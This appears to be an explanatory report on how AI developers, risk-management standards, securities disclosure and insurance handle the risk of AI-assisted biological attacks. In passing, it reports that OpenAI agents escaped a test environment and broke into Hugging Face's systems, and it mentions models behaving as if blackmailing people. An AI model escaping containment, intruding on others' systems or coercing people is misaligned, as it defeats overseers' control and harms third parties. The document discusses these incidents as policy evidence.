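The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, but most risk management remained voluntary. Anthropic's biology filters are expensive and have little direct benefit for paying customers.

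Developers may have given up more through other kinds of restraint. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 because it had decided that the model posed unusual cybersecurity threats. Amodei later wrote that by delaying, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training. OpenAI also put off going public while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

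Developers have also weakened safety commitments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections against biological misuse than for any earlier model. It had promised in 2023 to define the next level of protections before reaching this one, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not kept that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the next level, though not the detailed warning signs it had once promised. Trout cites reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release. None of this proves that competition was the cause, but it shows that a company can relax a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

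### The calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic committed on its own to one step, giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman promised the same. Amodei left limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries and, later, among governments.

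This roughly matches the payoff table's prediction. Each company would accept a demanding restriction if its competitors did too, but alone it offers something less demanding. Coordination is also difficult. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that antitrust authorities might not allow companies to agree on a pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, several developers signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House.

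Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he made his proposal. A slowdown that kept companies in the same order could benefit the leader. Mowshowitz supports the evaluators but writes that developers have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November Anthropic went further without waiting for the others, postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and pausing the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company is moving more than 100 employees to areas such as safety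 and security, but is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the postponement made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently did not see it as a disaster.

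Developers' motives are hard to infer from these actions. A biology filter could reflect concern for strangers, a wish to impress recruits, or fear of lawsuits and regulation. Restraint that gives competitors an advantage is better evidence of concern. The delay of Mythos is the closest example, although the estimate of how much Anthropic lost by it is Amodei's own. But the delay could also have protected Anthropic from blame for a wave of cyberattacks.

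Developers' motives matter less to the public than whether their restraint lasts when it becomes more expensive, and whether every developer shares it. An attacker can choose the least guarded model that is capable enough, so if nine developers pay for good filters and a tenth does not, the tenth may undo much of the protection the others provide.

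## What do a company's usual risk management tools measure, and what do they miss?

A developer that wants to prevent a biological attack still has to decide how much money and staff time to spend on that risk compared with its others. Large companies usually make such decisions with general methods that accountants, auditors and standards bodies designed for all kinds of businesses. Most of these are entity-focused risk tools, which measure a risk by its effect on one organisation. A company can also use them to count harm to the public, but it then has to decide for itself how much that harm matters compared with profit.

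### Risk to an organisation's objectives

The best-known general approach is ISO 31000, a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization as *Risk management* (2018). It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation managing the risk, and a consequence as an outcome that affects those objectives. If a company's only objectives are to make money and obey the law, a stranger's death counts as a consequence only if it costs the company money or gets it into legal trouble.

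ISO's process includes consulting stakeholders, meaning anyone a decision can affect. That includes the victims of a future biological attack, but no developer can consult them in advance. The standard is also only guidance. Companies can follow as much or as little of it as they like, and ISO says they can't be certified under it.

Many American companies prefer the framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. It covers enterprise risk management, which means identifying, rating and treating all the risks to a company's objectives in one system, so that directors can compare the risk of a lawsuit with the risk of a failed product. The 2017 framework defines risk as the possibility that events will affect how well a company achieves its strategy and business objectives. COSO also wants boards to set a risk appetite, the types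 and amount of risk they will accept in pursuit of value. A bank's board might accept some bad loans, for example, but no breaches of money-laundering law. The people who might die in an attack have no say in how much risk the board accepts.

This focus on the organisation does no harm when the organisation bears the loss. A wholesaler with a warehouse full of paint needs to know what a fire would cost the business, and the business would bear most of the total loss.

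### A biological attack in a risk register

Companies usually record their risks in a register, a table that scores each risk's likelihood and impact. A common method is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion uses these invented scales.

| Score | Yearly likelihood | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1% | Under $10 million |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $10 million to $100 million |
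| 3 | 5% to 20% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $10 billion |

A manager might add an entry to the risk register for a terrorist using the company's model to help cause an epidemic. If the manager puts the chance at 0.3% a year, the likelihood score is 1. The score would also be 1 at 0.005% or at 1%, so the register would not show the 200-fold spread in Parry and colleagues' forecasts.

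To score the impact, the manager has to translate the epidemic into losses for the company. The deaths count as lawsuits, the public's anger as lost sales, and the government's response as regulation that delays the next model. Together these would cost far more than $10 billion, so the impact score is 5. The finished register might look like this.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
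| The company loses a copyright suit | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Competitors hire away key researchers | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| A long service outage | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| A terrorist uses the model to help cause an epidemic | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If the board requires managers to act on every risk that scores 10 or more, they must act on the outage but can ignore the epidemic.

That ranking is wrong even for the company's owners. If the outage happens once a year and costs at most $100 million, the expected loss is at most $100 million a year. An epidemic that destroyed the company would cost the owners $100 billion, and a 0.3% annual chance of that is an expected loss of $300 million a year. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such scoring tables can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. Many risk managers know this and send any risk with an impact of 5 to the board, however unlikely.

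That rule would get the epidemic onto the board's agenda, but the board would still see only the company's share of the loss. An attack that kills 1,000 people and one that kills a million would both have an impact score of 5. At $10 million per life, the public loses $10 billion in the first case and $10 trillion in the second. For a company worth $100 billion, the smaller attack might cost $20 billion, while the larger one would wipe out the company and cost its owners $100 billion at most.

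More precise scoring would help only a little. If the company used dollar figures instead of scores, the larger attack would count five times as much as the smaller one, although it killed a thousand times as many people. Finer bands give a better estimate of the company's own loss, which stops growing at bankruptcy, as in Shavell's analysis, but they still leave out the harm to everyone else.

The register can also fail to show a safeguard's benefit. Suppose a new filter lowers the yearly chance of the larger attack from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would reduce expected deaths by 1,000 a year, but the likelihood score would stay at 1 and the total at 5. A manager who relied on the scores would see no benefit to weigh against the filter's cost.

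### When public safety is an objective

These failures come from how the hypothetical company uses its register, and ISO's definition of risk does not require them. ISO notes that objectives can have different aspects and categories, so an organisation can make public safety one of its objectives. The European Union Agency for Railways uses the same definition word for word in *Risk*, a glossary entry on safety management. A railway that aims to keep its passengers alive would count a passenger's death directly, whether or not the family sued. An AI developer could make it an objective that nobody uses its models to kill large numbers of people, and measure impact in deaths rather than money.

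A risk management tool that measured harm to society would still need a scale with enough steps. In the survey of 272 experts described earlier, Saeri and colleagues used five levels. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm ran up to a million deaths, so an attack that killed 1,000 people and one that killed 900,000 would both be severe. A scale this coarse was reasonable for comparing 24 very different risks, but a developer choosing between two biology filters would need a finer one.

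Two newer standards also cover harm to the public. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, addresses harm to people, communities and society as well as to organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, requires a company to assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, and to use the results in its risk assessment. NIST's framework has 72 subcategories of practices, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to justify each control they include or leave out, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues of what large companies disclose about AI.

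Neither standard sets a limit on how much risk to the public is acceptable. NIST's framework is voluntary and, according to NIST, does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the level of risk a decision-maker accepts. It advises developers to stop work safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently, but the developer judges whether such risks are present and what counts as sufficient. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Certification means that an auditor found the required management system in place, but the remaining danger to the public could still be large.

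### What gives such an entry weight?

Suppose a developer correctly records the epidemic in its register as a chance of a million deaths. It is considering the $300 million safeguard from the earlier examples, which cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. That would prevent 100 expected deaths a year, at $3 million each. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by their standard the safeguard is well worth its price. A company that had adopted the same figure in advance would have to buy it. Without a set figure, company policy would allow one manager to buy the safeguard and another to refuse it.

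An objective to protect the public therefore needs a budget, a rule for trading it off against money, and someone with the authority to stop a profitable release. Anthropic has gone further than most companies in making public benefit a formal goal. Its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, defines benefit to humanity as the "Company Purpose". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the phrase. But Anthropic tells investors it can't assure them that it will achieve this purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how its directors balance this purpose against profit, so the victims of an attack could not sue on that ground.

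Anthropic gives less detail about its safety budget. An earlier draft of the prospectus said safety work was "resource-intensive", had unclear returns and competed for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The draft gave no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic had separately reported that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July 2026. That figure probably leaves out most of the computing power used by the biology filters, which run when customers use the models. It doesn't show whether Anthropic spends enough on safety, but outsiders have few other figures.

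In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks the trust that elects most of the board looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. But a prospectus is also a sales document, so Anthropic had reason to sound like a normal company. Amodei says biology filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models, which suggests that the company gives public safety more weight than its prospectus implies.

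### What investors need to know

Securities law also measures risks against the company. American companies must tell investors about material risks, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends, much as in a risk register, on its probability and its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity".

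The same harm becomes less material as a company grows. An attack that led to $1 billion in damages could bankrupt a start-up worth $500 million. For Anthropic, which is worth more than $1 trillion, those damages would be less than 0.1% of the company's value. The public reaction would probably make the attack material to Anthropic too, but investors would then be reading about it because of the reaction rather than the harm.

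Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, shows how this works for catastrophes. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, while SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes a passage that names the design of biological weapons as a possible misuse of AI. Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards against this could "fail to operate as intended", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

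The prospectus then translates these dangers into harm to the business, as the manager did with the register. Anthropic lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm as the results if models improve too fast for adequate safety measures, and says these "could adversely affect our business". The prospectus treats a serious incident at another developer as a threat to the whole industry's reputation, followed by a public backlash and sweeping regulation. In NDTV's description of the passage on models that behave as if they were blackmailing people, the risk to Anthropic is public concern, litigation and scrutiny, "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm". By this logic, an incident can be a risk for investors even if it hurts nobody, and a death might not be one if nobody ever connects it to the company.

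Mowshowitz applies this logic to an extreme case when he compares Anthropic's bonds with its shares. He points out that the two investments would perform identically if the company's AI killed everyone. For someone deciding whether to buy the shares, human extinction is no worse than an ordinary bankruptcy in which shareholders lose everything.

The law requires companies going public to disclose risks to the investment, so any company in Anthropic's position would write in those terms. Doing so doesn't show that Anthropic cares only about its business. The 93 pages of risks don't prove unusual concern either. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. They also have a legal reason to do so, because investors find it harder to sue over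 a danger they were warned about.

The public can still learn from a document meant for investors. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic discloses that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that how well it checks customers' identities depends on how they access its models. Both facts bear on the chance of a biological attack.

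### What other companies tell the public

Anthropic's filing is unusual in naming catastrophe. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission for 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

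The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. On average, a company wrote 11 sentences about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, eight about competition, such as falling behind in AI, and five about risks the researchers classed as societal. None of the companies, which included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, mentioned dangerous capabilities, the category for abilities that could help cause mass harm.

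Even five sentences may overstate companies' attention to the public, because the researchers classified sentences by topic and not by who would suffer. One of their examples of a societal risk is a warning from Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, that attackers using AI will make cyberattacks more frequent and more serious. An investor would naturally read that as a danger to Baker Hughes. The largest technology companies tended to attribute societal risks to misuse by third parties and rarely acknowledged their own role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the law requires companies to disclose only risks material to the business or its investors, so a company's silence about a harm doesn't prove that its managers haven't considered it.

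*Unmitigated?* (October 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by looking beyond legal filings. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including annual reports, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles. A language model picked out passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the earlier expert survey, and people checked the results for every company.

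Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The most common topic was discrimination, which 41% of the top 100 acknowledged. For the five risks that the experts rated most severe, the next table compares the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, if nobody takes new measures, with the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged each risk.

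| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

The experts' percentages need some caution. A catastrophe meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not comparable with the forecast of about 0.3% a year for a large human-caused outbreak. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than most, and they had no proven record as forecasters. Even so, there was no sign that companies acknowledged the more severe risks more often. Across all the risks,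 the correlation between severity and acknowledgment was slightly negative (−0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

"Weapons and cyberattacks" may not be an exception, because the category combines biological weapons with hacking. Hackers target companies, so the 35% is weak evidence of how many companies have considered a pandemic.

The experts had rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk, meaning how much the industry would suffer. Among the top 100, companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point on that five-point scale. The experts had also rated how responsible developers, suppliers of computing power and other groups were for addressing each risk, but Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between those ratings and the risks that companies acknowledged. This is what one would expect if companies were thinking mainly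 about their own losses.

The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose models. Of these, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against human goals. The experts had held these developers so responsible partly because they make the design decisions that later safety depends on. One participant said that people affected by AI "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

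The study has gaps that matter for biological misuse. It excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew the sample in December 2025. It also excluded reports on individual models, where developers tend to publish their biological tests. A company may manage a risk well without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. Of the 173 companies invited to correct the record, 16 replied. A low overall percentage is less worrying than a developer not discussing dangerous capabilities, because a soft-drink maker, for example, has no obvious reason to discuss them.

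### Reporting harm to outsiders

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 uses a different test, "double materiality", for what companies should disclose. A company must report how environmental and social problems affect its finances and how its own activities affect people and the environment. Either effect is enough to make a matter reportable. The company judges the severity of a harm by how grave and widespread it is and how hard it would be to put right, regardless of the cost to shareholders.

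Under that test, an attack that killed a million people would be far more serious than one that killed a thousand, even if both bankrupted the developer. Likelihood also counts, but for harm to human rights, severity comes first. The directive has no AI-specific reporting standard, though, and companies decide for themselves whether misuse of a model falls under its general standards on communities and consumers. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in yearly turnover, which would exclude many small developers.

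Saeri and colleagues propose a scheme for AI that would partly achieve the same thing. Every large company would report on a few common risks, then on the risks to which its industry is especially vulnerable, and then on the risks for which its role in AI makes it responsible. Under the last requirement, a developer would have to report on biological misuse no matter how little it stood to lose. They also want companies to state which safeguard addresses which risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk each measure addressed. Under the current international reporting scheme, the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, a developer could describe its whole risk management process without naming any AI risk.

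Disclosure can change what companies do. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite. But the chance of an attack is harder to measure than emissions, and a developer can't publish every detail of its defences without helping attackers. It can acknowledge the risk, describe its safeguards in general terms, and give the details to a regulator in confidence, though few governments have a channel for such reports.

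### Techniques worth keeping

Several ordinary risk management techniques would work just as well if they measured losses to society instead of losses to the company. Murray recommends three of them to AI developers. Banks put one person in charge of each type of risk and have these risk owners meet regularly as a committee. At an AI developer, an owner for biological misuse would follow new evidence, such as the laboratory trials, and would be accountable for gaps in the safeguards. Without an owner, the team that trains the model may assume that the team running the filters is handling the risk. The owner would also need enough authority to delay a release, because otherwise they could do little except report problems.

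Murray's second recommendation is independent audit, by a separate group inside the company and by an outside organisation. Two sets of auditors are more likely to find a faulty filter or a test result stated with too much confidence. But an auditor who checked only whether managers had followed the board's risk appetite would approve the register above, in which the epidemic scored 5 and nobody had to act. An auditor acting for the public would also need to question the scoring scale and the risk appetite itself.

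He also suggests borrowing from FAIR, a method for measuring cybersecurity risk that separates the threat from the defence. Suppose that two people a year seriously try to use a developer's model for a biological attack, that the safeguards stop 95% of such attempts, and that 2% of the attackers who get past them succeed. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.2\%.$$

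If better safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the chance falls to 0.04%. If a more capable model attracts six attackers instead of two while the safeguards stay the same, it rises to 0.6%. A single likelihood score would be 1 in all three cases. The separate figures show whether the danger is changing because of the attackers or the developer's own defences. Estimating them also makes the developer consider what attackers want, which Murray thinks developers tend to neglect when they start from the technology.

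However, the loss that FAIR usually measures is again the organisation's own. It counts the reactions of customers and regulators only as costs to the company. A developer could keep FAIR's probability calculation and multiply the result by the deaths and economic damage that an attack would cause across society.

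## Can insurance put a price on catastrophic misuse?

A fire insurer charges more for a wooden warehouse than for a brick one with sprinklers, so the owner of the wooden one pays for the danger every year, even if no fire ever starts. Liability insurance, which pays the damages a company owes to others, could in principle make AI developers pay now for the risk of a future attack. But insurers sell far too little cover for their premiums to reflect the cost of a pandemic. They might achieve more by inspecting developers and setting conditions for cover, though probably only if governments made the insurance compulsory.

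### How an insurer can make a company more careful

An insurer can charge riskier companies higher premiums, inspect them, require particular safeguards, make them pay the first part of any loss, or refuse a claim if they broke the terms. It may also value protection that its customers would ignore. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gains nothing from the protection this gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house that doesn't burn. Trout (2026) uses this example in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* to explain why insurers have sometimes acted as private regulators. Car insurers, for instance, paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

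Insurance can also make a company less careful, an effect known as moral hazard. In his 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout argues that the result depends on whether this effect is larger than the effect of insurance in making companies more careful. In the studies he cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, but insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful. His explanation is that an insurer that could lose a very large sum on one policy has good reason to watch that customer closely.

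Liability insurance covers only harm for which the insured company is liable. If the widow in the earlier example can't prove that the model was necessary for the attack, the insurer owes her nothing. An insurer that expects victims to win one case in ten will charge for at most a tenth of the damage. It can also reduce its payouts by hiring better lawyers, which does nothing to prevent an attack. The widow's husband may have had life insurance, which pays out no matter who was at fault, but the life insurer and its other customers bear most of that cost.

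### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers prefer risks that resemble car accidents. The table compares car accidents with the biological misuse of an AI model, using conditions that insurers commonly apply.

| Condition | Car accidents | Biological misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent losses | Millions of drivers, who mostly crash separately | A few frontier developers; one pandemic could bring claims everywhere at once |
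| Accidental losses | Mostly | The developer doesn't intend the harm, but the attacker does and can adapt to safeguards |
| A clear time, place and cause | Usually | Investigators may never learn which model the attacker used |
| A record to price from | Decades of claims | No record; forecasts of a large outbreak differ by a factor of 200 |
| A bounded loss | Yes | Possibly $16 trillion |
| An affordable premium | Yes | Perhaps, for a few hundred million dollars of cover |

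The size of the loss is the hardest problem to overcome. According to Trout, American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and everything else they cover. Cutler and Summers' estimate of the losses from COVID-19 is about 15 times that surplus.

The lack of a record is less of an obstacle to pricing than it seems. Trout finds that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have recognised them, even with little data, and that the ruinous losses come from dangers they never considered. Life insurers, who plan for pandemics, coped with COVID-19, while insurers who covered businesses against interruption lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Insurers all now recognise the danger that AI might help a biological attacker.

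To price that danger for one developer, though, an insurer would also have to know how much the developer's model helps and how well its filters work, and developers know far more about this than insurers do. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged that generative AI as a whole failed three of nine standard tests of insurability, including the ones on the maximum loss and on this gap in knowledge, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026).

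From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. A $500 million policy at 10% would cost $50 million a year. If the insured event had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the median forecast made after the laboratory trial for a large human-caused outbreak, the insurer's expected payout would be only $1 million a year. The comparison is rough because the policy would cover other catastrophes too, but most of the premium would probably be a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

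### What developers can buy in late 2026

A policy from the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. CSIS puts the usual maximum for specialised AI policies at $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI had more by October 2025, with about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

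Companies in older industries can buy more coverage. Airlines and nuclear operators have single policies in the low billions of dollars, and a company might reach Trout's ceiling of $20 billion by combining policies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to National Law Review.

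Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Most of those policies don't mention AI, and the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April, CSIS reports. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG, one of the large insurers that obtained one, said it had no plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients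 to go elsewhere.

For a biological attack, older exclusions may matter more. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He expects insurers to exclude chemical and biological harm whenever the law lets them. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost the industry $32.5 billion, until the US government agreed to share the largest losses.

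Disputes over such wording can last for years. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion to the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023 and settled in January 2024. If a foreign government helped people release a pathogen, a developer's insurers could make the same argument.

### What a $2 billion policy would change

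Suppose a developer had to carry $2 billion of cover, far more than it can buy now. In the earlier example, a $300 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $16 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.09%. Even if the developer were certain to be held liable, the safeguard would lower the insurer's expected payout only from $2 million to $1.8 million a year. An insurer that knew the risk exactly would therefore take $200,000 off the premium. With $20 billion of cover, it would take off $2 million.

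Premiums with a large charge for uncertainty would reward safety more. If the insurer charged 10% of the maximum payout, or $200 million a year, and cut the premium by a tenth for using the safeguard, the developer would save $20 million, but the safeguard would cost 15 times that.

The insurer could instead make the safeguard a condition of cover, but it would have little reason to. The condition would save the insurer $200,000 a year and cost the developer $300 million, so both would be better off if the developer skipped the safeguard and paid a slightly higher premium. The insurer's losses stop at $2 billion however many people die, so it has the same problem as a judgment-proof developer. It would insist on cheap precautions, such as a second check on customers who ask for access to a model's biological abilities, and these could be worth having. But self-interest would not lead it to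 require the level of safety that society would prefer.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the market for insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most insurers instead relied on questionnaires, which might establish that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Since insurers couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones, they based premiums mainly on revenue and industry, and companies learned that better security would not make their insurance cheaper.

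Past claims were also a poor guide to future losses because attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. In some cases, lawyers supplied by insurers kept investigators from recording what had gone wrong, because victims might use the findings in court. This lowered the customer's liability but made later attacks harder to prevent.

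Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect the same or worse from AI. They think insurers could collect good data on self-driving car crashes but not on AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks, where there will probably never be many incidents to learn from and experts disagree on the best precautions. They want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm happens.

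Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and most require basic protections such as two-factor authentication. He also argues that a crude premium is better than none, because one that rises with the scale of a company's business at least discourages the company from expanding a dangerous activity too fast.

This second argument is sound in theory but weak at the amounts insurers could cover. A $200 million premium would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, hardly enough to slow a company down. A premium based on revenue would also be the same with or without biology filters. Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case on whether prices alone will make models safer.

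### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout agrees that the market won't produce good results by itself. His employer sells AI insurance, but he finished the research before he joined and the company did not fund it. He warns against a law that would require many AI companies to carry modest cover, say $100 million, for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims to come in before learning about the risk.

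His alternative would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and the policies could not exclude biological weapons. These developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive keeps the risk inside the same company and is not independent enough to object to a release. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) had earlier argued for compulsory cover on the grounds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, so the companies that need insurance most may be the least willing to buy it.

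Since no ordinary insurer would sell such a policy, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies cover them jointly, at a higher price. He points to evidence that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers with outside shareholders. Their members know the business, watch one another, and all benefit from research that prevents accidents. Developers could also lend engineers who understand the models to the mutual.

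Whatever the size of the policy, a mutual could also help companies adopt safeguards that none would buy alone. In the earlier example of a backlash, no single company would pay $60 million for a safeguard that was worth $100 million a year to all five together. If the five owned a mutual, they would have reason to make that safeguard a condition of membership. This is a better argument for a mutual than any based on premiums, although it covers only the industry's potential losses and not the public's.

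Trout sees a danger in giving one insurer the whole market. Because negligence depends largely on what other companies do, a single insurer can limit its payouts by making sure every customer meets the usual standard while discouraging anyone from raising it. He would avoid this by combining the mandate with strict liability, under which meeting a low standard is no defence.

He also concedes that insurers find deliberate crime harder to reduce than accidents. If the mutual's members all install good filters, an attacker may switch to an open-weight model from a developer outside the mutual. The mutual would have no power over that developer and might not have to pay a claim, so it would have little incentive to prevent the switch.

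### How nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring a rare disaster. American utilities mostly refused to build reactors in the 1950s because no insurer would offer them affordable cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this by requiring operators to carry insurance while limiting what they could owe. Congress has extended the act several times, most recently until 2065.

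The money for victims of a nuclear accident comes in layers. The first is a policy of about $500 million for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, whichever of them caused it. Operators pay this second layer only after an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) puts it at about $13 billion, but an inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor, so the total for roughly 95 reactors is now nearer $15 billion.

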